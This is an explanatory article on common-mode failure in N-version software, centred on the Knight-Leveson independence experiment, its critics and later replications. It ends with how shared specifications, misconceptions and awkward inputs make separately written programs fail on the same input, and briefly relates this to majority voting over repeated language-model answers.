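# Common-mode failure in N-version programming, and in redundant reasoning calls that share concepts

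## What N-version programming is and why it needs independent failures

N-version programming is a method for making computer systems tolerate mistakes in their own software. Several teams write separate programs, called versions, from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a voter chooses the output that most of them agree on. N is the number of versions, in practice two, three or four. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) described the method in papers of 1977 and 1978, and builders of railway signalling, reactor protection and airliner flight controls have since adopted it. They hope that the other versions will outvote any one version's mistake, but this works only to the extent that the versions make their mistakes on different inputs.

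### Why copies are not enough

Engineers used redundancy to protect hardware before anyone tried it on programs. Components fail unpredictably, and when one fails, an identical component will most likely still be working, so a machine with three copies and a majority vote can tolerate the loss of any one. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk applied two-out-of-three voting at a low level inside the computer and used an IBM 704 mainframe to simulate component failures in a hypothetical machine built that way.

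A program gives a wrong result because somebody made a mistake while specifying, writing or changing it, not because it has worn out. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that a program that has failed once on a particular input will always fail on that input until someone removes the mistake. Three copies of the program will therefore give the same wrong result, and the vote will accept it. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, starts his account of N-version programming from this problem, since copying software also copies its faults. The exception is faults that appear only under rare conditions of timing or load. For these, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, accept identical channels, because a retry will often miss the trigger. Faults that can be reproduced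 at will need separate designs.

On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, a backup unit failed for the same reason as the unit it was backing up. The rocket carried two units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both units were still running an alignment routine that served no purpose after lift-off. The routine converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, for which the software had been written, and the number became too large to fit. The standby unit shut itself down, and the active unit followed. The main computer could not switch to the standby, which had shut down during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. It then read diagnostic data as flight data and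 swung the nozzles to their limit, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the shutdown rule on the programme's habit of providing only for random hardware failures, which a backup handles well. Separate programming probably would not have saved the flight. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' requirements, which also specified that the processor should stop after any exception of this kind. Two teams following those requirements could each have produced a unit that stopped.

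### How the method works

A coordinating team first writes the specification. Avizienis wants it to state everything the program must do but not how to do it, because every hint about the solution pushes the teams towards the same one. It sets out the functions, time limits, inputs, starting state and the points in the computation at which the voter will compare results. He calls the specification the "hard core" of the method because an ambiguity or omission in it can lead otherwise independent teams to make related mistakes.

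The teams then write their versions in isolation and may not talk to one another. A team with a question sends it in writing to the coordinating team, which replies to that team alone or to all of them and keeps the correspondence. If two versions later contain related faults, someone can search the correspondence for where the fault passed between them. Avizienis calls such a route a "fault leak". His examples are a casual conversation, a flaw in everyone's training or manual, and the same faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions). Where practical, the teams also use different languages, algorithms and tools. The coordinating team tests each version before accepting it.

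When the system is in use, a supervising program gives every version the same inputs, keeps the versions in step and collects their outputs at each comparison point. The voter applies a generic rule that allows for small numerical differences and trivial ones such as extra spaces in text. If three versions of a flight program compute an angle of 4.01, 4.02 and 9.70 degrees and the allowance is 0.05 degrees, the voter passes on a value from the first two, and the supervisor can reset the third version using the state of the others. This repair does harm if most of the versions hold the same wrong state. With only two versions, a disagreement leaves no majority, so the system can only shut down safely or recover by some other means.

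Brian Randell's group at Newcastle upon Tyne developed a rival method, the recovery block, in the same period. It runs one program, checks the result with a test written for the task, and runs an alternative program if the result fails. Because an N-version voter needs no such test, it can serve any task, but it can select a result only by agreement among the versions.

The idea of checking a calculation by repeating it is much older than electronic computers. Avizienis traces it to Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1834 that the surest check on errors was to have "separate and independent computers" (people who calculated for a living) do the same work, and that the check was better still if they used different methods. Three years later, Charles Babbage proposed arranging a complicated formula in two distinct ways for his calculating engine. If the results agreed,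 he wrote, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all."

Work on N-version programming began at UCLA in early 1975 under the name "redundant programming". Avizienis and Chen reported on 27 separately written versions in 1977 and on another 16 in 1978. Their 1977 paper rested on what they called a fundamental conjecture, that the same fault is much less likely to appear in two or more versions if the teams work separately. Avizienis later added two more conjectures. The first was that the more the versions differ, the less likely two teams are to make, by chance, mistakes with the same wrong result. The second was that if a related mistake does get into two versions, their differences may still lead to different wrong outputs, which the voter can tell apart.

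### Faults, failures and independence

The conjecture is about faults, but the vote depends on failures. To see the difference, suppose three teams each write a program that returns the number of days in February of a given year.

A *fault* is a mistake in a program's text. For example, the first team's program treats every fourth year as a leap year, although most century years are not. A *failure* is a wrong result on a particular input, such as 29 days for February 2100, which will have 28. Despite the fault, the program is right for nearly every other year that anyone is likely to enter.

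A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, for whatever reason. Suppose the second team's program stores only the last two digits of the year, so it treats 2100 as 2000, which was a leap year, and also returns 29. The two faults are unrelated, but the voter receives two answers of 29 and one of 28, so it outputs the wrong answer.

A *common-mode failure* is a coincident failure with a shared cause, so redundancy doesn't protect against it. For example, two teams might make the same mistake because the specification wrongly defined every fourth year as a leap year. Avižienis and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for failures caused by errors that the system's detection mechanisms cannot tell apart.

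Failures are *statistically independent* if knowing that one version has failed doesn't change the probability that another has. Suppose versions A and B each fail on one input in a thousand. If their failures are independent, B also fails on one in a thousand of the inputs on which A fails, so both fail together on one input in a million. Independent versions sometimes fail together, so a single coincident failure proves little. The evidence against independence is that versions fail together more often than the product of their individual failure rates predicts.

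### The arithmetic of the vote

A program does the same thing every time it gets the same input, so Littlewood and colleagues treat the input as the source of chance. Nobody knows which input will come next, and the program gets some inputs wrong. The failure probability *p* is the chance that the next input is one of those.

A 2-out-of-3 system works if at least two of its three versions are right, so it fails if two or three are wrong. There are three ways to pick the two that are wrong, and if failures are independent each has probability p × p × (1 − p). All three are wrong with probability p × p × p. Adding these up gives

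3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.001 and independent failures, the result is 0.000002998, or about 3 failures in a million inputs, against 1,000 in a million for a single version. A 1-out-of-2 system, which works if at least one of two versions is right, fails even less often, with probability p², or one in a million. An example is a reactor with two shutdown programs, either of which can stop it. The relative gain from voting shrinks as the versions get worse and disappears at p = 0.5. Above that, the majority is wrong more often than a single version.

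The formula comes from hardware, and textbook accounts state the condition it requires. In lecture slides on fault-tolerant computing, Malaiya (2020) derives the same expression for three identical modules and lists "statistically independent failures" as an assumption. Independence is why the formula can multiply the versions' failure probabilities. In general, the chance that A and B both fail is the chance that A fails times the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. If the versions always fail together, the second chance is 1 and the product is p. The 2-out-of-3 system then fails on 1,000 inputs in a million, the same as one version, but costs three times as much to write.

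Real versions fall somewhere between these cases, and even a small fraction of shared failures makes the system much less reliable. Suppose each version still fails on one input in a thousand, but some fraction of those failures occur on inputs where all three versions fail, and the rest are independent.

| Share of each version's failures common to all three | Failures of the vote per million inputs | Gain over one version |
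|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 333 times |
| 1% | 13 | 77 times |
| 10% | 102 | 10 times |
| All | 1,000 | none |

If even one in a hundred of the versions' failures is shared, shared failures make up most of those that get past the vote. Removing the faults that aren't shared then hardly helps, and voting can never reduce the failure rate by a factor of more than one divided by the shared fraction. The UCLA group knew of this danger early. Avizienis describes a model he published with two colleagues in 1980, in which the reliability of the voted system depended strongly on how correlated the versions' failures were.

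The formula can overstate the chance of a bad output because it counts any two failures as a system failure. If two versions are wrong in different ways, the voter has no majority and can raise an alarm instead of passing on a bad value. (When the output is yes or no, two wrong versions always agree.) The formula also assumes a perfect voter, which understates the chance of a bad output.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, separates two easily confused assumptions. The weaker one is that separate development leads to different faults and so makes coincident failures less likely. The much stronger one is that failures are independent, so one can multiply their probabilities. The 1977 conjecture makes the weaker assumption, but the figure of 3 in a million requires the stronger one. As the February example shows, versions with entirely different faults can still fail together.

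The wording of the conjecture also made it hard to test. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson quote Avizienis's later statements of it, which refer to a "low probability" of similar errors, and object that nobody can test a low probability without a number attached. They tested statistical independence because it has an exact meaning, much of the discussion of the method implied it, and some practitioners assumed it. Their 1986 experiment with 27 versions led them to reject independence.

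### What the method was meant to save

Writing a program three times costs more than writing it once, but proponents expected to save some of that money in testing. Knight and Leveson quote a 1984 paper in which Avizienis suggested that combining versions that had not gone through verification and validation, the usual checks before release, might lower cost and raise reliability. By 1990 he was making a milder claim, that faster release and a smaller investment in verification might balance the higher initial cost. He also described small firms in scattered places competing to supply versions. He expected effort to move towards the specification, where "a dime spent on specification is a dollar saved on verification."

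Having several versions also makes testing easier. Testers need to know the right output, and for a complicated calculation, finding it can be as hard as writing the program. They call this the oracle problem. With several versions, they can run thousands of generated inputs through all of them and examine only the cases where the outputs differ, treating agreement as a stand-in for correctness, as Babbage did. Avižienis and colleagues list this practice, called back-to-back testing, among the ways to supply a reference when none exists.

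Both savings depend on the versions not being wrong together. Back-to-back testing finds a mistake that one team made but misses one that every team made in the same way. A project that replaces its other tests with back-to-back testing will therefore tend to remove the faults that the vote would have masked anyway and keep those that the vote cannot mask.

People often use language models, which generate text in reply to a question, with much the same hope. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Users ask the question several times and take the majority answer, expecting the other calls to outvote an occasional mistake. The formula for the vote applies here too, and the multiplication in it is valid only if the calls fail independently.

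## The Knight–Leveson experiment and its critics

By the early 1980s several groups had written programs in duplicate or triplicate, but none had set out to measure whether the versions failed independently. Two groups working on nuclear reactor software assumed independence and relied on back-to-back testing, which misses mistakes the versions share. Other groups found the same fault in several versions, but their studies could not support a statistical test. Knight and Leveson designed an experiment solely to measure whether versions failed independently, and reported it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

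### The design

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, gave the same specification to students in graduate and senior undergraduate classes. Nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a program in Pascal. Most had worked in computing for only a few months, usually in holiday jobs, but two had more than five years' experience outside their degrees.

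The students had to write part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. Their program receives up to 100 points, each representing a radar echo, and decides whether to unlock the button that launches an interceptor. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether some of the echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers using rules that change from one input to the next. It outputs 241 true-or-false values, made up of a 15-by-15 table, a list of fifteen values and the launch decision.

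The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in a smaller study with three versions. Programmers in that study found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it. This largely removed the most obvious reason for separate teams to make the same mistake.

The students worked in isolation and put their questions in writing, as in UCLA's method, but they could consult any books or mathematicians, as commercial teams would. Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. The finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated cases, with a different set for each program. A single set would have removed the same faults from all the programs and hidden some of the shared mistakes Knight and Leveson were looking for.

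Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random cases. Knight and Leveson checked the results against a 28th program, the reference program, which the Research Triangle Institute had already run on several million cases. They recorded a failure if any of a version's 241 results for a case differed from the reference program's, or if the version hit an error such as taking the square root of a negative number. This method would miss a mistake that all 28 programs shared, but counting such a mistake could only raise the number of shared failures. Each case represented an unusual radar event. If one such event occurs every ten minutes, a million cases correspond to about twenty years of use.

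### The results

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, about half of the 18,962 failures recorded for all versions. Most programs were more reliable than their authors had guessed. However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases.

| Versions failing on the same case | Number of cases |
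|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then occurred in versions from both universities, so habits that students picked up at one university are unlikely to explain these faults. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those cases. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together even once in the million tests. Version 7, also from Virginia, failed 71 times, always together with versions 12 and 14 from Irvine. Some versions had no failures in common with those from the other university. Version 24, from Irvine, failed 260 times but never on the same case as a Virginia version.

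### The test of independence

Knight and Leveson then worked out on how many cases two or more versions would fail together by chance alone. They took each version's observed failure rate as its failure probability, p1 to p27. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given case is the product

P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27).

To get the probability that exactly one version fails, replace (1 − p1) by p1 in this product, then do the same for each of the other versions in turn, and add up the 27 results:

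P1 = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + p2/(1 − p2) + … + p27/(1 − p27)].

The remaining probability belongs to cases on which two or more versions fail:

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1.

With the observed rates, P0 is about 0.9812, P1 about 0.0187 and Pmore about 0.00013.

Let K be the number of cases, out of n, on which two or more versions fail. Under independence K follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. When n is large, this distribution is close to the normal curve, so one can express the distance between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations:

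z = (K − n·Pmore) / √(n·Pmore·(1 − Pmore)).

Knight and Leveson ran n = 1,000,000 tests and found K = 1,255 on which more than one version failed, giving z = 100.51. That value implies an expected count of about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the versions failed together about ten times as often as independence predicts. A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Chance could not plausibly explain the result, and the later dispute was about whether the experiment resembled real software development.

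The test does not depend on which faults caused the failures. Knight and Leveson argued that, for someone relying on the system, it matters only that programs fail on the same input, not why.

### What a vote would have gained

The 1986 paper has no figure for how often a voted system would have failed, but its published counts are enough to calculate one. There are 2,925 ways to pick three of the 27 versions. Suppose k versions fail on some case. A group of three then loses the vote if it contains two of the failing versions and one of the others, or three of the failing versions. The number of such groups is

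C(k,2) × (27 − k) + C(k,3),

where C(k,2) is the number of ways to choose two things out of k. This comes to 25 groups when two versions fail, 73 when three fail and 588 when eight fail. Multiplying each figure by the number of cases in the table above, and adding up, gives 107,324 lost votes. Divided among 2,925 groups, that is about 37 for each group in a million cases.

An average single version failed 702 times in the million, so voting made failures about 19 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have lost about one vote in the million. It actually lost about 34 times as many. Knight and Leveson later published a rounded failure rate for three-version systems of 0.00004, or 40 in a million, which agrees with the voted failure rate calculated here.

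The average hides large differences between groups. Of the 2,925 groups, 335 contain at least two of the six versions that never failed, so their majority was always correct. Other groups gained little or nothing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a voted system of three versions must fail at least as often as any two of its versions fail together. Any group that includes versions 8 and 20 therefore fails at least 323 times in the million, however good the third version is. If the third is version 3, which failed together with version 20 in 325 cases, the system fails more often than version 8 alone.

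### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent errors does not hold for the problem they used. They wrote that they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and that others would have to run similar experiments before anyone could generalise.

They also said their result meant that a voted system may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence predicts, and denied that it meant N-version programming does not work or should never be used. A project might still reach its reliability target by using more versions, provided it predicted reliability with a model that allows for coincident failures. They advised waiting for more evidence when the reliability analysis of a crucial system assumed independence.

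About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They thought none of these came from a defect in the specification, but they left two explanations open. Programmers may tend to make the same mistakes, such as overlooking a special case in geometry, or the shared mistakes may be the ones that compilers and tests are least likely to catch.

### The objections from UCLA

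Knight and Leveson first presented their results in July 1985. Over the next few years Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that a better development process would have led to a different result. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in a reply published nearly five years after the first presentation.

Avizienis wrote that the results measured a "casual programming process" and not N-version programming as UCLA had developed it. His group complained that the students had followed no required standard, that the rules for isolation and communication were missing, and that 200 acceptance test cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that not imposing a single method on everyone did not mean there was no method. The 1986 paper did set out rules for isolation and communication, which matched UCLA's.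 The students had tested their own programs before submitting them, and the 200 cases served only to confirm that each program was fit for the experiment.

Knight and Leveson compared their figures with those of four other experiments to show that their versions were not unusually poor. Three came from UCLA: Chen's 1978 programs, Kelly's 1983 programs, and a 1987 study with Honeywell in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages. The fourth was a NASA project.

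| Experiment | Versions | Faults per version after development | Test cases | Failure rate, one version | Failure rate, three versions | Independent failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1.6 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | No |
| Chen | 7 | not reported | 32 | not reported | 0.10 | not tested |
| Kelly | 18 | not reported | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | not tested |
| NASA | 20 | not reported | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | No |
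| UCLA and Honeywell | 6 | 1.8 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported | not tested |

Knight and Leveson's versions failed far less often than the UCLA versions whose failure rates are known. They conceded that the comparison with Kelly's results may be unfair, because Kelly may have chosen difficult test cases. They also agreed that their procedures would not be sufficient for life-critical software. But the UCLA group had only conjectured that stricter procedures would reduce shared failures, and the little evidence available suggested otherwise. In a study of eight versions, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made versions fail together. Knight and Leveson suggested that this was because programmers and the people who write the tests may tend to make the same mistakes.

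The UCLA group's most substantial argument came from the Honeywell study. Its six teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and 11 more were found afterwards, with only one identical pair in each set. Avizienis and Lyu presented this as a major disagreement with the 1986 result. Knight and Leveson answered that the study had counted faults, whereas a vote depends on failures. Many of the faults that made their own versions fail together looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Nobody had published the Honeywell study's failure rates, so it was impossible to tell whether its versions failed independently. The fault counts also give some reason for caution, since identical faults made up 2 of the 82 removed before acceptance but 2 of the 11 found later. With numbers this small the difference may be chance, but it fits the idea that shared faults survive testing better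 than others.

Joseph objected to the definition of failure. He argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, so two versions that are wrong in different ways should not count against it. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. Otherwise, one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it stop every time. Joseph's objection is reasonable for systems that can shut down safely when their versions disagree, but it is weak for the launch problem. Each of that problem's 241 results is either true or false, so two wrong versions can disagree only by being wrong about different results. A later analysis at Virginia used voting on each result separately, and Knight and Leveson reported that the outcome was identical.

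The critics also called the problem too small, because the specification was six pages long and one program needed only 327 lines. The Honeywell study had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that both problems were small by industry standards, and that the Honeywell specification was longer because it told the teams which algorithms and data structures to use. They had deliberately left out such details, which would have made the versions more alike.

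Both the UCLA experiments and Knight and Leveson's used students as programmers. Avizienis pointed out that the UCLA students had worked in pairs, for pay, over a summer, but Knight and Leveson could not see why that would make similar errors less likely. One of their Irvine programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, yet made mistakes that caused failures coinciding with those of a Virginia student who had none. One programmer is weak evidence, and their experiment could not measure how a full set of professional teams would have done. Bishop describes a European project in which experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a simple reactor protection program. Testing found no design mistakes, but two of the teams shared faults that came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification.

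Bishop raises a more serious doubt about the launch problem itself. Its specification combines many conditions with a logical OR, which can hide an error in a program until certain inputs expose it. Those inputs tend to expose errors in every version. He estimates that this effect alone could multiply coincident failures by ten to a hundred, and concludes that the problem may be "something of a 'worst case'". Replicating the experiment on a different kind of problem would therefore be more useful than repeating the original.

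### The NASA replication

NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored such an experiment in 1985, and people from both sides of the dispute took part. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), which Knight and Kelly co-authored, reports the results. Twenty teams of two graduate students, at North Carolina State, UCLA, Illinois and Virginia, wrote the versions in Pascal over ten weeks. The program estimates the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors and must keep working when some of them fail. Because the program is mostly arithmetic, Bishop sees little scope in it for the hidden errors he suspects in the launch problem.

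Testing was much heavier than in 1986. Every version went through 75 acceptance cases and then 1,196 certification cases before the researchers ran it on another 920,746. But the specification was new and contained mistakes. The project's report, *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*, has an appendix of more than 200 questions the developers asked about the specification.

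The versions again look different when their faults are counted. According to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, system testing of the twenty programs exposed 61 distinct faults, and fewer than 12% of these showed any positive correlation. Most of the shared faults were trivial to detect, and the only two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

*Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) tabulates how many of the twenty versions failed on each of the 920,746 cases. Seven versions never failed. Exactly two versions failed together on 21,173 cases and three or more on another 372, with up to eight failing at once. Two or more versions therefore failed together on 21,545 cases. If the versions had failed independently, fewer than 5,000 such cases would be expected, however the 97,942 total failures were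 divided among the versions.

Most of these cases came from a few unreliable programs. Walker and Caglayan put three versions in a low-reliability group, and two of those three failed together on 21,135 cases. Removing them would have changed the results a great deal. The ten best versions failed only three times in total, but two of those failures were on the same case.

Walker and Caglayan also support the reply's point about counting faults. They list 14 pairs of versions whose failures coincided because both teams had the same misunderstanding, and another 17 pairs in which unrelated errors caused coincident failures.

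The method used above for the 1986 data gives about 5,300 failures per million for an average single NASA version and about 410 for an average 2-out-of-3 system. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 13, but if the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been at most 85 per million. Bishop reports a factor of 4 for the same experiment, and the rounded rates in Knight and Leveson's table give 30. The versions failed much more often when a sensor broke down during the run than when none did, so the gain probably depends on how much weight the analyst gives to each condition.

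The gain also varied widely among groups of three. Bishop reports that between 60% and 80% of the possible groups masked every failure, depending on the operating conditions, but about one group in ten reduced failures by 20% or less. A project that buys three versions gets only one of the possible groups and cannot easily tell in advance how much that group will reduce failures.

### A later experiment with fewer shared failures

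Lyu, one of the original critics, later helped to run the sensor problem again. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) describes how 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote versions in C from the corrected specification in 2002. Their programs had to pass about 1,200 acceptance cases. In 100,000 further cases, 30 of the 34 versions never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times, and two versions failed together on only 57 cases. One of the two was always version 34, whose team had hard-coded values to suit particular test cases.

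Cai and colleagues conclude that a three-version system would be 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than a single version. That range is too high because of an arithmetical mistake. They divide the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, but each pair of versions belongs to 32 of those groups, so each coincident failure makes 32 groups fail. Corrected, their simple count gives about three failures per million for a 2-out-of-3 system, against about 1,390 for a single version, which is still an improvement of about 460 times.

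The total number of coincident failures in their data is also close to what independence predicts. Multiplying the failure rates of the four faulty versions gives an expected 63 coincident failures, and there were 57, so the 1986 test would not have rejected independence here. But some pairs of versions depart from independence, in both directions. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, where independence predicts 8, and versions 22 and 29 never failed together, where it predicts 17.

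This is the best evidence in these experiments for the UCLA view that a careful process can remove most shared failures, but it is limited. Only four versions failed at all, and the Hong Kong experiment differed from NASA's in its specification, language, team size and acceptance tests, so we cannot tell which of these made the difference.

### How far such experiments can reach

These results don't settle whether N-version programming is safe enough for an airliner. In practice, US aviation rules allow a critical system no more than about one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue that an experiment can detect shared failures only if they are common enough to turn up during the tests. In their example, three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a voted system would fail about three times in 100 million hours. If shared failures actually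 occurred once in 10 million hours, the independence assumption would be wrong, but researchers would have to test for more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of seeing one. An experiment can therefore show that independence fails for programs of modest reliability, as the 1986 and NASA experiments did, but not that it holds at the level where aircraft builders would most like to rely on it.

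## How separately written programs come to fail on the same input

In the 1986 count, the versions failed together about ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. To find out why, Knight and Leveson's group searched the programs for the faults behind the failures. They found 45 and wrote a correction for each. They could switch the corrections on selectively, which let them match faults to failures. Many of the faults occurred in only one version. The others had several different causes, some of them outside the programmers' control.

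### The same misconception

Several of the launch conditions require a program to compute the angle formed by three radar points and compare it with a limit. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. This is correct in exact arithmetic, because the cosine always falls as the angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees. But computers have limited precision, and Knight and Leveson had told all the programmers to use a supplied comparison function that limited it further. The cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees. The cosines of 179.95 and 179.98 degrees differ by about 0.0000003, so a function that ignores differences below 0.000001 treats them as equal. The angles themselves differ by about 0.0005 radians, which is 500 times that tolerance.

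The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version that had it, but it made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times. A shared misconception therefore does not always do much harm to a vote. Eight is still far more than chance would produce. Even if all four versions had failed 206 times, independent failures would be expected to coincide only about 0.25 times in the million cases.

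A mistake about straight lines had a stronger effect. One condition depends on whether three points lie on a line, which a program can check by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case, which caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first version failed on all 37 cases where the second failed. If the two had failed independently, the chance of even one coincidence would have been below 1%. Knight and Leveson attribute the different totals to how the omission interacted with the rest of each program.

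Most of the faults that did not cause correlated failures were more ordinary. One programmer wrote a function that returned no value on one of its paths, so the program used whatever was in memory and failed 607 times. Another typed y[i] for y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. Slips like these can occur anywhere in a program, but the straight-line mistake can occur only at a special case in the geometry, which every version had to handle. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. According to the summary in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a few categories of fault, most prominently in the geometric calculations, caused most of the coincident failures.

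### Different mistakes, same awkward input

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that programs with apparently unrelated faults failed on the same inputs because those inputs were special cases that caused difficulty in several parts of the solution at once.

Bishop describes two versions of the NASA sensor program that had different faults in the module that detects faulty sensors. A fault there makes the program use too many or too few sensors and give a wrong answer. Both faults were likely to show when a sensor's status changed, so such a change could cause a burst of coincident failures.

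The group's formal model explains how unrelated faults can make programs fail on the same input. As Knight and Leveson summarise it in their reply to their critics, the relationship lies in the functions that the programs compute along the paths an input takes, not in particular faulty statements. An input sends a program along one path, and the statements on that path, correct and faulty together, compute some function of the input. The program fails if the result differs from what the specification requires. The inputs on which it fails make up its failure region. Two versions fail together on the inputs where their failure regions overlap, so whether their failures are independent depends on how large this overlap is.

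This is why reading two programs and finding different mistakes doesn't establish that they fail independently. The overlap in their failures also depends on everything else on the path and on how often each input occurs in use. Finding the same mistake in both programs doesn't settle how often they will fail together either, as the cosine and straight-line faults show. The number of faults is also a poor guide to how often a program fails. Version 22 had three faults and failed about eleven times as often as version 26, which had seven.

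Failure regions also vary greatly in size. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) maps the regions for two faults in version 6, varying two coordinates and holding the other inputs fixed. Both regions were solid, with no correct results inside, but mapping the smaller one took a grid 200,000 times finer. The report also found that faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare. Two faults much more often gave the same wrong output on some inputs and caused separate failures on others.

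Bishop traced another source of overlap to the structure of the problem. His group switched on individual faults in early versions of the European reactor protection programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused coincident failures. Some clusters of pairs had almost the same degree of dependence, although the faults had little in common. The cause was a logical OR, which masked a wrongly calculated condition unless all the other conditions were false. Bishop suspects the same effect in the launch problem.

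Suppose two versions get the same condition wrong, on fractions a and b of the inputs, and their mistakes are independent of each other and of the other conditions. Let P0 be the fraction of inputs on which the other conditions are all false. The versions then fail at rates a × P0 and b × P0, and they fail together at rate a × b × P0. Multiplying their failure rates would give a × b × P0², which is too low by a factor of 1/P0. If the other conditions are all false on 2% of inputs, the versions fail together 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though their mistakes on the condition are independent.

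The same measurements included pairs of faults that coincided less often than they would by chance. In one program a fault could only turn a 0 into a 1, and in the other the corresponding fault could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two functions were never wrong on the same input.

### The specification that every version inherits

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from the specification. The cosine and straight-line faults support this view, since both came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis or geometry.

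In the European reactor project, by contrast, the only faults that testing exposed came from the specification. Five occurred in a single version, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two occurred in two versions. Good quality control had apparently removed the teams' own design mistakes but not those that came from the specification. Knight and Leveson had cleaned up their specification and given it to less experienced programmers, so the two results are compatible.

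An ambiguity in a specification is less dangerous to a vote than an error. Voas and Kassab's *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity* gives the example of a specification that tells programmers to calculate altitude by adding two quantities when they should subtract one from the other. Every team that follows the instruction correctly will get the wrong altitude. An ambiguous instruction may divide the teams, and the vote can mask the wrong reading if only a minority adopts it. Five of the seven reactor faults were of this kind, which a three-way vote can mask.

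Poor communication of a specification can cause shared faults even when the specification is sound. Bishop reports that versions shared two faults in the UCLA and Honeywell flight-control study. One came from illegible text and the other from a team's failure to act on a change to the specification. The group amended its procedure, and a later flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell found no specification faults after acceptance testing.

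The launch specification had weaknesses, although they may not have affected the experiment. ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) describes the software verification company's attempt to prove parts of a student program for the same problem correct. One launch condition uses the distance from a point to the line through two others, with a separate rule for when those two coincide. ORA's engineers pointed out that the required answer jumps when they do. As the two points approach each other, the distance to the line can tend towards anything from zero to the third point's full distance from them, depending on the direction of approach. Versions that handled nearly coincident points differently could therefore disagree widely. ORA suggested, as one remedy, assuming that any two points are either equal or clearly apart. The 1986 data met that assumption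 because Knight's group had rounded all coordinates to the nearest 0.1.

### Shared textbooks, compilers and libraries

Teams that never speak to one another may still have read the same books, as Knight and Leveson's programmers were free to do. ORA's report gives an example of a familiar formula that can cause trouble. School trigonometry gives the area of a triangle from two sides and the sine of the angle between them. If two corners nearly coincide, the angle becomes meaningless and a program that uses this formula may behave unpredictably, even though the area is still well defined and other formulas calculate it safely. Separately written programs that use the school formula will therefore run into difficulty on the same triangles.

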